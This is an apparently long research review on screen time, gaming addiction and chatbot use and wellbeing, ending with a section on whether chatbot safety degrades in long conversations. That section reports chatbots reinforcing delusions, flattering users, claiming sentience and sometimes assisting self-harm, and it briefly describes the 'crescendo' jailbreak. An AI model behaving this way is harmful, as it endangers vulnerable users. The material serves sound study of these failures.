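*Screen Time, Child Depression, and Anxiety During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Yoshizawa, Rafeedie and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 studies of 29,581 children and adolescents. Some studies measured hours of screen use, and others measured problematic use. Across both kinds of study, screen use correlated with depression at 0.175 and with anxiety at 0.157, close to the average correlations for hours of use in other groups.

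The researchers then tested whether the type of measure affected the result. For anxiety, the correlation was about 0.15 higher in studies of problematic use than in studies of duration. If every sample counted equally, that would imply correlations of about 0.27 for problematic use and 0.12 for duration. Yoshizawa and colleagues do not report this difference for depression, although their method called for the same test. The earlier meta-analyses of social media that May and colleagues cite suggest a similar gap for depression.

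The evidence for the anxiety gap is thin. Only five of the 21 anxiety samples measured problematic use, and the reviewers marked down three of those five studies for poorly described statistics or large amounts of missing data. A fourth study, with 5,581 participants, was an outlier. Removing it lowered the overall average correlation to 0.135, but Yoshizawa and colleagues don't report whether the gap between the two measures remained. The studies also took place in different countries and used different anxiety questionnaires, which may explain some of the gap.

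If the gap is real, it is large by the standards of this field, but a correlation of 0.27 would still identify individuals poorly.

### Engagement and addiction in gaming

Video game researchers have had to separate enthusiasm from addiction for longer, because many healthy people play for dozens of hours a week. The psychologist John Charlton analysed which signs of computer addiction tended to occur together and found two groups. Later researchers applied this division to games. *Core and Peripheral Criteria of Video Game Addiction* lists withdrawal, relapse, conflict and problems as core criteria, which indicate addiction. Salience (thinking about the game all day), tolerance (wanting to play more) and mood modification are peripheral criteria, which seem to indicate only high engagement.

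Hours are still related to addiction. *Predicting Video Game Addiction Through the Dimensions of Consumer Video Game Engagement* reports that in a study by Charlton and Ian Danforth, addicted players played games for twice as many hours a week as highly engaged players. But even with an average difference of that size, a limit based on hours can misclassify many players. Suppose a game has 1,000 engaged players and 100 addicted ones, and that half of the addicted players but only a tenth of the engaged ones play for more than 40 hours a week. A 40-hour limit would flag 150 people, of whom 100 would not be addicted.

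Kiszka and colleagues (2024) describe gaming time and gaming disorder as weakly or moderately associated, and note that most players don't develop a problem regardless of how long they play. They cite a paper by Orsolya Király and colleagues titled "Intense Video Gaming Is Not Essentially Problematic." Something similar may be true of social media. In *International perspectives on social media use among adolescents*, Boniel-Nissim, van den Eijnden and colleagues (2022) found that social well-being was highest among intense users whose use was not problematic.

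The DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, defines internet gaming disorder by symptoms and harm rather than hours. According to *Game Addiction Scale Assessment Through a Nationally Representative Sample*, the definition requires gaming that causes clinically significant impairment or distress, along with at least five of nine criteria in the past 12 months. The criteria come from those for substance use and gambling disorders, and the manual lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs further research. A threshold in hours would count a professional player as ill and miss a student who plays less but is failing a course because of gaming.

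*Generalised Versus Specific Internet Use-Related Addiction Problems* describes a proposal by Tao and colleagues for diagnosing internet addiction that required six hours of recreational use a day for at least three months. Long use alone was not enough for a diagnosis, which also required preoccupation, withdrawal, at least one other symptom and impairment in daily life.

### Do compulsion scales already contain the harm?

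Compulsion scales may predict harm partly because some of their questions already ask about harm. *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming* points out that gaming scales often mix questions about engagement with questions about harm to well-being or functioning. If a boy reports on such a scale that gaming has ruined his schoolwork, we learn little from a second questionnaire that finds he is struggling at school.

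Other items overlap with distress less obviously. A child who uses social media to forget about problems already has problems, and losing access to a game may upset an anxious child for the same reasons other setbacks do. When children fill in both questionnaires themselves, a bad week can raise both scores. Hours don't have this built-in overlap, although a low mood can still distort people's estimates.

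Xiao and colleagues partly avoided this problem, because suicidal behaviour is distinct from the signs on their scales and they also used parents' reports. But according to Techno Sapiens, the final interviews covered the past few years. A girl who had suicidal thoughts at 12 and used her phone to escape them could score high on addictive use as a result, and the researchers would still count her thoughts as an outcome.

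A stronger test compares each person's scores with their own usual level. A random intercept cross-lagged panel model uses several surveys to estimate each person's stable level of compulsive use and of symptoms. It then tests whether a rise above someone's usual level of compulsive use predicts a rise in their symptoms at the next survey, after accounting for how high the symptoms already were. A boy who scores high on both scales only because he is always gloomy doesn't create an effect in this model.

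Boer and colleagues used this model with 543 Dutch adolescents, surveyed three times, a year apart. When an adolescent's problems with social media rose, attention difficulties rose a year later, with standardised effects of 0.31 over the first interval and 0.50 over the second. Impulsivity rose only over the second interval, and hyperactivity did not rise over either. More frequent use did not predict any of these three outcomes, and none of them predicted later use or problems. This is good evidence that the link is not completely circular, because attention difficulties overlap less with the scale than general distress does.

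The study is weaker evidence that the amount of use is harmless, because it measured how often adolescents checked and posted, which is closer to Ben's frequency than to Ana's hours. It was also too small to reliably detect an effect as weak as the 0.06 that Vasconcellos and colleagues found for children's screen time.

Remondi and colleagues applied the same kind of model to 1,562 Italian adolescents surveyed three times over a year. The outcomes included anxiety and low mood. A rise in problematic use predicted a later rise in emotional symptoms, with an effect of about 0.16, and a rise in symptoms predicted a later rise in problematic use, at about 0.18. Compulsive use may therefore be both a cause and a result of distress. The study didn't measure hours, so it can't show whether compulsive use predicts distress better than hours do.

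Remondi and colleagues cite three earlier studies with conflicting results. Among Chinese undergraduates, depression and anxiety predicted later problematic use, but not the reverse. Among American adolescents, smartphone dependency predicted later depression, but not the reverse. The third study, of adults, found no effect in either direction.

These models can't remove overlap that changes over time. If a girl's mood starts to fall in June, she may first report using social media to escape and only later report feeling depressed. The scale would then have picked up the start of her depression, but her depression would appear in the model as an effect of compulsive use. A more direct test would be to remove the items about distress and impairment and check whether the rest still predicted harm better than hours. Boer and colleagues and Remondi and colleagues used the full scales.

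Some circularity is acceptable in screening. A service trying to find people who are struggling can reasonably ask whether they have tried to stop and failed, or whether they are losing sleep because of their use, even if the answers partly describe harm that has already happened. But a chatbot company already has records of every user's hours, while it has to ask users about loss of control or look for signs of it in their messages.

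## Do people who use chatbots more fare worse?

In most studies so far, people who use chatbots more fare slightly worse on average. They tend to see less of other people and depend more on the chatbot, and some studies also find them lonelier or more depressed. But most of the people studied chose how much to use the chatbot, so it is hard to tell whether the extra time made them worse off.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

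The most detailed figures come from the trial by Fang and colleagues, who asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. 981 people completed the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of conversation. The versions were text, a formal and neutral voice, and a warmer, more expressive voice. Some participants received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Others received an impersonal one, such as coming up with ideas for budgeting, and the rest could choose any subject.

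Participants rated their loneliness and said how many relatives and friends they were in touch with, could confide in, and could ask for help. They also answered questions about emotional dependence, such as whether they could bear to lose access to the chatbot, and about problematic use, such as whether they had tried to cut down and failed.

The researchers then compared people who spent more and less time with the chatbot each day, adjusting for their earlier scores, age, gender and assigned group. The table shows the difference in final scores for each additional standard deviation of daily time with the chatbot, first in points and then in standard deviations of the outcome, calculated from scores early in the trial. For comparison, the last column shows the difference in final scores for people who started one standard deviation higher on that outcome.

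| Outcome | Spread of early scores, in points | Difference per SD of daily duration, in points | The same difference, in SDs | Difference per SD of early score, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | 0.77 | 0.034 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Socialising with people (0 to 5) | 0.92 | −0.054 | −0.06 | 0.87 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | 0.73 | 0.106 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | 0.35 | 0.040 | 0.11 | 0.72 |

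Heavier users did worse on all four outcomes, but not by much. The loneliness score averages eight answers, each on a four-point scale. A difference of 0.034 points is equivalent to about one in four heavier users changing one answer by one point.

Early scores predicted final scores much better than daily duration did. A participant who began one standard deviation lonelier than another was expected to finish 0.88 standard deviations lonelier, about 20 times the difference associated with daily duration. For emotional dependence, the early score was about five times as strong a predictor as duration. The early scores for dependence and problematic use were measured at the end of the first week, after participants had some experience with their assigned chatbot, so these figures leave out any effect of time spent during that week.

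Some of the link with problematic use probably comes from the questionnaire itself. Two of its 11 statements are about spending more and more time with the chatbot and devoting excessive time to it. Heavier users should agree with these more often even if their use does them no harm. The questions on emotional dependence don't mention time, so the link with emotional dependence is more informative.

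Fang and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for all four links, but these may be too small. Their regression table lists 981 observations, while its degrees of freedom imply 4,905, or five for each participant. Treating five records from one person as if they came from five people can make an estimate look up to 2.2 times as precise as it is. After a correction of that size, all four links would still be statistically significant, with loneliness closest to the significance threshold.

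### Why the trial reveals little about long sessions

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants a chatbot version and a type of conversation, but not how much time to spend chatting. Participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day and could continue for longer. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might become lonelier and chat more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study wouldn't account for that change.

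The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Across the nine groups, loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week, and so did socialising. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Heavier users were lonelier than lighter users, but the trial therefore can't show whether they were lonelier than they would have been without a chatbot.

The biggest problem for judging a time limit is that nobody used the chatbot much. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole month, which is less than Ana spends in one Saturday session. Even the heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes a day, less than a quarter of two hours. We can't assume the trend continues for people who chat for three hours at a stretch, since it might flatten out or become much steeper.

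Some people do use chatbots that heavily, including for emotional support. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* surveyed 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49 online in October 2025, and 5.5% reported regularly spending hours discussing their mental health with AI. Many of them would reach a time limit, but nobody in the trial used ChatGPT nearly that much.

Only 981 of the 2,539 people enrolled in the trial completed it. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row or averaged fewer than ten messages per session. This removed some of the lightest users and may have made any link between use and outcomes harder to detect. People who disliked the chatbot or felt worse for using it may also have been more likely to leave.

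### Were the heavier users already isolated?

Phang and colleagues, who analysed the same trial in a companion paper, found that participants who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot only slightly longer. The correlation was −0.09, so socialising accounted for less than 1% of the variation in use.

The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising over the month was stronger, at −0.217. It is larger than the standardised difference of −0.06 in the table partly because one person's score changes much less over a month than scores differ between people.

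Prior isolation doesn't seem to explain why heavier users saw less of other people by the end of the trial. Participants who began with little social contact tended to gain some, and those who began with a lot tended to lose some. Phang and colleagues suggest that this was regression to the mean, since someone who has an unusually quiet week when a study begins will probably have a more typical one when it ends. Heavy users were slightly less social to begin with, so this tendency would have increased their social contact.

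A warning sign can reflect isolation that existed before the trial as well as isolation that developed during it. Together, the correlation of −0.09 and the results in the table imply a correlation of roughly −0.14 between daily duration and socialising at the end of the trial. That is close to the averages for older kinds of screen use, and daily duration would be about as poor a guide to which people are isolated.

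The link between daily use and loneliness is harder to separate from the traits of people who use the chatbot more. In an exploratory analysis, Fang and colleagues added dozens of personal traits and opinions to their model. The coefficient for daily duration and loneliness fell from 0.034 to 0.01 and was no longer statistically significant. People who tended more strongly to become attached to others, and people who avoided their own emotions, became lonelier. The coefficient for emotional dependence fell only to 0.08, and the one for socialising hardly changed.

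This suggests that personality explains much of the small link with loneliness. But the added variables included opinions participants gave at the end of the trial, such as whether they saw the chatbot as a friend. Extra time with the chatbot may have shaped those opinions, so adjusting for them could hide part of the effect of that time, much as adjusting for parents' distress could in the screen-time studies.

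### The heaviest users

An average can hide serious harm to a few users, so Phang and colleagues divided the trial's participants into ten equal groups by total time spent using the chatbot. The groups with the most use had statistically significant declines in socialising and increases in emotional dependence and problematic use. This suggests that time spent may be most useful as a warning sign at the extreme, but each group had only about 98 people, and even the heaviest use was less than half an hour a day.

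The heaviest users also used the chatbot differently. Participants in the top tenth by total use were most often those assigned the expressive voice with no set subject. Among participants who could talk about anything, the share of casual conversation and small talk rose with total use. Because the extra minutes went disproportionately to chatting for company, it is hard to separate the effect of time spent from the effect of what people did during that time.

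Phang and colleagues also studied ChatGPT users outside the trial. They defined a power user as anyone who, on any one day, was among the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users speak with ChatGPT in real time. They compared power users with a random sample of other people who used the feature. In November 2024, 1,743 power users and 2,333 people in the comparison group answered a short survey.

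The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend or found it more comfortable than talking face to face, though power users were slightly more likely to do so. Power users were also slightly more likely to be upset by changes to its voice or personality.

The small differences may understate the contrast between heavy and light use. The comparison group also used the voice feature, and people in both groups could choose whether to answer. The survey probably missed many of the feature's heaviest users, because it appeared only on ChatGPT's website and the feature was at first available only on phones. Its questions were mainly about how people saw ChatGPT, and it didn't use an established questionnaire to measure loneliness or depression.

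The researchers used software to check both groups' conversations for emotional content, and it found more among the power users. But when they looked at about 6,000 power users individually, most showed any given emotional sign rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a small number of people they appeared in more than half of conversations. A company that flagged all 6,000 for heavy use would have included many people whose conversations were rarely emotional.

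Among power users with at least 14 days of activity, signs of emotional use mostly stayed level or became less common over time. They increased for a small group, but Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives caused the increase.

### A year on Character.AI

Four weeks may be too short for harm to develop. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. It measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from other people.

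Their main measure of use, "interaction intensity," is closer to a questionnaire about dependence than to a measure of time. Only one of its seven questions is about how long people chat each day. Another is about how many chatbots they would feel at ease discussing private matters with. The rest are about whether chatting is part of their everyday activity and daily routine, whether they are proud of it, whether they feel out of touch without it, and whether they would be sorry to lose it. Someone who spends 20 minutes every night with a beloved character could therefore score higher than Ana, whose sessions last three hours.

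People who scored higher on this scale at the start did not have significantly lower well-being a year later, after adjustment for their earlier well-being and their use at the second survey. The standardised coefficient was −0.03 (p = 0.509), compared with 0.75 for earlier well-being.

Zhang and colleagues did find a small indirect link, through people who remained heavy users. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense at the start tended to have use that was 0.42 standard deviations more intense a year later. Each standard deviation of later intensity went with well-being 0.08 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two figures gives an indirect link of about −0.03.

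Zhang and colleagues found another small link through time spent with other people. One standard deviation more intensity at the second survey went with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time with others, and one standard deviation less in-person time went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about −0.02. They take this as support for displacement, the idea that chatbots take up time people would otherwise spend with each other.

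Both indirect links depend on answers that people gave in the same survey, so the order of events is uncertain. If a user's closest friends moved away during the year, he might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to characters more. His answers would look the same as if the chatbot had displaced his friends. The first survey didn't ask how much time people spent with others in person, so the researchers couldn't check whether heavy users had always spent less.

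Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing problem by simulating what people's use might have been between the two surveys. They blended each person's answers from the start and the end in different proportions. The link between use and lower well-being held in every blend, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier answers. We would expect this if some of the link came from low well-being increasing use, or from a recent event affecting both. The simulation used only the two sets of survey answers, so it couldn't rule out either explanation.

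The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they were no longer active on the recruitment platform. Each standard deviation of intensity of use at the start lowered the odds of returning by about 37%, and each standard deviation of well-being lowered them by about 27%. The people who returned tended to be lighter users and less happy than those who dropped out. The researchers used a standard statistical correction, but it can't show what happened to heavy users who quit the platform because they were doing badly, or because they were doing well and no longer needed it.

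Using chatbots for companionship predicted well-being no better than intensity did. When Zhang and colleagues identified companionship use from users' descriptions of their relationships with the characters, its indirect link with lower well-being was −0.02. When they used the main purpose users selected from a list, the link was −0.01 and not statistically significant.

### Does purpose matter more than frequency?

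Surveys of the general public cover more people, but they usually ask how often people use AI, not for how long. The largest here, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. On a depression questionnaire with a maximum score of 27, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, after adjustment for income, education and other demographic differences. Those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than non-users.

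Ben's 56 visits a week would put him in the most frequent group, but people in that group showed no sign in the survey of being more depressed than those who used AI once a day. The association was strongest among people aged 45 to 64 and not significant among those aged 18 to 24, although the usual worry is about young people.

These figures also allow a rough test of frequency as a warning sign. About 32% of daily users had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 26% of everyone else. Flagging every daily user would have identified 688 people with such symptoms and 1,464 without them. It would have missed 4,797 others with symptoms, many of whom rarely or never used AI.

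Perlis and colleagues then asked whether people used AI for personal reasons, work or school. When they included all three in one model, only personal use was linked with more depressive symptoms (0.31 points higher). People who use AI heavily at work may therefore have no higher risk. But the survey took place at a single point in time, so personal use might lead to depressive symptoms or result from them. The analysis also didn't adjust for earlier loneliness or psychiatric diagnoses. Frequent social media use doesn't explain the link, since it was unrelated to frequent AI use in this sample.

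*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between how often students used AI and their depressive symptoms (a standardised coefficient of −0.016). However, students who used AI to search for information, translate or create things had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for writing assistance, programming or companionship had slightly more.

The link with companionship (0.039) was smaller than the links with writing assistance (0.060) and programming (0.057), which is a reason not to treat emotional use as risky and practical use as safe. Students who are struggling with their courses may be both more depressed and more likely to ask for help with an essay. Adding all eight purposes to the model raised the share of variation in symptoms that it explained from 3.8% to 5.9%, so most of the variation remained unexplained.

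The trial by Fang and colleagues is more informative about cause because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Participants given personal prompts ended up 0.032 points lonelier than those who could choose any subject, after adjustment for time spent, which is about the same as the difference associated with one standard deviation of daily duration. But they were 0.058 points less emotionally dependent and had slightly less problematic use.

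The link between time spent and harm also depended on the kind of conversation. Among people who could talk about anything, one standard deviation more daily time was associated with 0.079 points less socialising, compared with about 0.027 points less among those given impersonal prompts. But extra time was more strongly linked to emotional dependence among people with impersonal prompts. This may mean that people can come to rely on a chatbot for advice and decisions without confiding in it. However, participants could change the subject after starting with the prompt, so the heaviest users in that group may have spent their extra time on personal matters.

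### Experiments that change the chatbot or the amount of use

If time were the main cause of dependence, people who spent similar amounts of time with different chatbots should become about equally dependent. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk with an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, which ranged from cold and formal to very warm, with simulated emotions and personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned each participant to one version and to either emotional or political topics.

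The warmer versions made people more attached. Participants with the warmer versions rated their sadness when conversations ended about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than those with the colder ones. Emotional topics raised reliance on the AI by about 9 points compared with political topics, and the gap grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of developing dependence. They estimate that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. When they compared warm conversations about emotional topics with cold ones about politics, they estimated one additional person for every 11.

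Session length couldn't have distinguished these groups, since the researchers asked all of them to have the same short conversations on the same schedule. The trial shows that a few minutes a day can produce quite different levels of attachment, depending on the chatbot and the topic. Time may still matter, because sadness at the end of conversations also rose over the four weeks, particularly in the last one, when participants were about to lose access.

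Greater attachment didn't lead to clearly worse mental health within a month. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being combined) or social health (loneliness and social contact combined). People assigned to emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people assigned to political ones.

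Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial, in which another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had a month of emotional conversations, and slightly worse than that of people who had a month of political conversations. The emotional conversations may therefore have failed to improve emotional health rather than harmed it. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. Even in the longer trial, people had at most about three and a half hours of conversation in total.

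In a trial by Zhao and colleagues, existing users gave up AI assistants, which reduced their loneliness and increased their social interaction. Because the trial changed the amount of use directly, it is better evidence that use itself can do harm than any correlation between use and loneliness. The result fits the displacement that Zhang and colleagues propose. It may differ from the results of Kirk and colleagues because the trial studied people with established habits instead of assigning everyone a few minutes of use a day.

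An experiment in which people give up AI can't show whether a third consecutive hour does more harm than the first, or whether three hours on Saturday are worse than the same three hours spread over a week. Fang and colleagues measured daily duration, Perlis and colleagues measured frequency, and Zhang and colleagues combined time with attachment. To test session length itself, researchers would have to randomly assign regular users to either a few long sessions or many short ones, with the same total time each week.

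## Do chatbots become less safe as a conversation gets longer?

Some chatbots become less safe as a conversation gets longer, while others become more careful over the same conversation. The decline in safety comes from the text that builds up in the conversation, so it would happen even if long use had no effect on the user.

Even if a chatbot's rate of unsafe replies stays constant, a long conversation is more likely to include an unsafe reply than a short one because it contains more replies. Spreading the same number of replies across many new conversations wouldn't reduce that risk. Restarting helps only if there is drift, meaning that the share of unsafe replies rises as the conversation goes on.

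### Why replies can drift

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it draws on everything in its context window, which holds the company's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) note that the original ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, so it lost the start of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. Some models now have windows of over a million tokens.

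A large context window keeps the early instructions available, but they become a smaller part of the text as the conversation grows. If a company's instructions take up 500 tokens, they make up 10% of the context at 5,000 tokens and less than 2% at 30,000. Their influence doesn't have to shrink in proportion, since training can teach a model to give instructions extra weight, but the model has much more other text to process. Morrin mentions a more general problem called context rot, in which a model's performance gets worse as its context grows.

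The model's own replies also become part of the text it responds to. Language models pick up patterns from this text without further training, which is called in-context learning. If a chatbot has spent 40 messages playing a mystical character, its most likely next reply is in the same character. People trying to get around a model's safeguards exploit this. In a "crescendo" attack, they start with a harmless request and build each new one on the model's last answer. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may affect users who aren't trying to get around the safeguards.

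Agreement can then accumulate. A user might mention that a neighbour's lights seem to flash in a pattern, and the chatbot might call this an interesting observation. Encouraged, the user says the lights are signals. The chatbot now has to continue a conversation in which both sides have treated the pattern as real, and chatbots already tend to agree with users. Each reply may go only slightly further than the last, so none looks like a clear failure.

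None of this changes the trained model, so a new conversation starts from the same point as the first, unless the service carries over memories from earlier chats.

### From the Bing cap to OpenAI's long-conversation test

In February 2023, soon after launching a chatbot in its Bing search engine, Microsoft capped sessions at five turns and daily use at 50, counting a question and its reply as one turn. The company explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model." According to Search Engine Journal, the problem occurred in sessions of 15 or more questions, and Bing cleared the context when each session ended. Comeau (2023) reported in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* that Microsoft raised the limits within days to six turns per session and 60 per day.

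The session cap fits the claim that the model itself deteriorates, since a user who reached the cap could immediately start a new topic. The daily cap is harder to justify this way, because every new session began with an empty context.

OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), saying that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules.

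Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a test of this weakness. It compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 in conversations where the user asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. Morrin describes results for up to 40 turns, in which the August version gave fewer acceptable replies as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version stayed steadier. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, even though it had chosen scenarios in which failure was especially likely.

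This is good evidence that a widely used model drifted, because OpenAI measured safety at different conversation lengths. It also suggests that a company can greatly reduce drift within a few months without shortening conversations. But OpenAI tested its own product on only one kind of request, and a model that reliably withholds suicide instructions could still gradually start agreeing with a delusion.

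### Has the problem shrunk since then?

OpenAI's later results are mostly better than those of August 2025, but not every release improved on the last. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports tests that typically use very long conversations containing bad replies from older models. In the mental health test, which covers delusions, psychosis and mania, the share of acceptable replies was 25.1% for the August version of GPT-5, 94.4% for the October version and 88.3% for GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November.

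OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. It gave no starting score, so it is unclear how often responses are still unsafe.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, then reported scores for several models. In these tests, software plays a difficult user and adapts to the chatbot's answers over a long conversation. Each score is the share of the chatbot's messages that followed OpenAI's safety policies.

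| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |

On self-harm, the share of unsafe messages fell from 18.4% to 3.3% and then rose to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls the rise statistically significant, but it found no matching increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the next model made significant gains in conversations about self-harm and violence where typically no single message reveals the danger.

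OpenAI builds these tests around cases that its models handle badly, so the failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use. To estimate the ordinary rate, the company took real conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break the company's mental health rules, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5. The estimate covers conversations of every length, so we can learn little from it about the longest ones.

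Unsafe replies in long conversations have therefore become less common in ChatGPT since August 2025. It is harder to tell whether the drift itself has shrunk since October 2025, because the later scores are averages over whole conversations. A model that failed in 10% of its messages throughout could get the same score as one that made no mistakes at first but failed often near the end.

### The same conversation, given to different models

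Nicholls and colleagues tested how five models from four companies responded to the same conversation history at three lengths. To create that history, one of the researchers played "Lee," an invented user who was depressed and withdrawn, in a 116-turn conversation with an older version of ChatGPT. By turn 50, Lee and the chatbot were treating the world as a possible computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee believed he could edit reality.

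The researchers sent each model a set of test messages after none of this conversation, the first 50 turns, or all 116. They presented the earlier replies as the model's own. Human raters scored the answers for risk and safety. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were riskier overall and tended to get worse with more context, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. The safer models often took responsibility for the earlier replies and used the existing relationship to steer Lee towards help.

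Context can therefore make a model either less safe or safer, depending on whether it treats the earlier conversation as a shared set of beliefs or as evidence that something is wrong. The full history was about 30,000 tokens, less than a quarter of GPT-4o's context window, so the decline in safety didn't depend on filling the window.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for covering only five models and using a loosely controlled script. The loose script matters little when comparing the models, because they all received the same finished text. A bigger problem is that the conversation became more delusional as it became longer, so the study can't separate the effect of length from the effect of delusional content. To do that, the researchers would also have needed to send the same test messages after 116 turns of harmless talk.

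Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real conversations instead. They gave newer models 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and asked the models to write the next reply. Every model showed less delusional and sycophantic behaviour than the original chatbots had, but the rates remained high. When GPT-5.4 had more context, it produced more delusional content and discouraged violence less. The content of the earlier messages didn't fully explain this, which is some evidence that length itself matters. But the researchers gave models no more than 20 messages at a time, which is short compared with the conversations in which people came to harm.

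The improvement over the original chatbots is also smaller than it looks. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and it also behaved much better when the researchers ran it again. They had selected conversations that went badly, so a second attempt was likely to go better even with the same model. The replay also left out features such as memory across chats. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between models tested through the API, which most researchers use, and the same models in the ordinary ChatGPT interface.

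In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), open-source models gave safe responses 85–100% of the time on the first turn, but these rates didn't reliably predict how the models behaved later in the conversation.

The number of turns before a failure also depends heavily on what the user says. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, 2026) tested three models in long mental health conversations. The models first overstepped a boundary after an average of 9.21 turns when the simulated user followed a fixed sequence of increasing pressure, and after 4.64 turns when the user adapted to their replies. A fixed limit of eight turns would have come before the average first failure with the fixed sequence, but after it with the adaptive user.

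### What 19 harmful chat histories contain

The most detailed evidence from real users is the study of delusional spirals by Moore and colleagues, who examined 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from the logs of 19 people. Some answered a public call for volunteers, some came through a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists referred others. The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of messages came from chats with GPT-4o.

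The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, or labels, for what a message might contain. Examples include a user expressing a delusion, a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and either of them expressing romantic interest. They then had a Gemini model apply the codes to every message, using the three previous messages as context.

Members of the team coded 560 messages themselves to check the labels. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.566 between the software and the majority of human coders, and 0.613 among the humans. The software rarely missed anything, but it labelled too much. The human majority rejected its code for 116 of the 299 checked messages it had labelled.

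Accuracy varied widely between codes. Kappa was 0.898 for a chatbot expressing romantic interest and 0.886 for a chatbot claiming or implying sentience, but only 0.028 for a chatbot expressing friendship. The findings about romance and sentience are therefore more trustworthy than those about friendship, and the overall percentages may be too high. Each kappa value is based on only 20 messages.

According to these labels, the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot at least five times. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

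Moore and colleagues also tested whether certain messages went with longer conversations. They counted how many messages followed each one, and compared messages with and without a given code at the same relative position in their conversations. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. The researchers suggest that these topics could promote heavy use or result from it, and that safeguards against them may weaken over many turns.

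### Do long conversations produce these claims?

The result means that romantic messages were concentrated in conversations about twice as long as others, because comparing messages at the same relative position amounts to comparing the total lengths of their conversations. For example, a message halfway through a 40-message conversation has 20 messages after it, while one halfway through a 400-message conversation has 200. The result doesn't show that declarations of love came before conversations grew long, or that they became more common towards the end, as drift would predict.

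Differences between users could also produce the result. One participant's median conversation had 196 messages and another's had six. If the first participant's chats were also more romantic, romance and length would be correlated across the sample even if they were unrelated within each person's chats. The researchers widened their error margins to account for many messages coming from the same person, but that doesn't remove this confounding.

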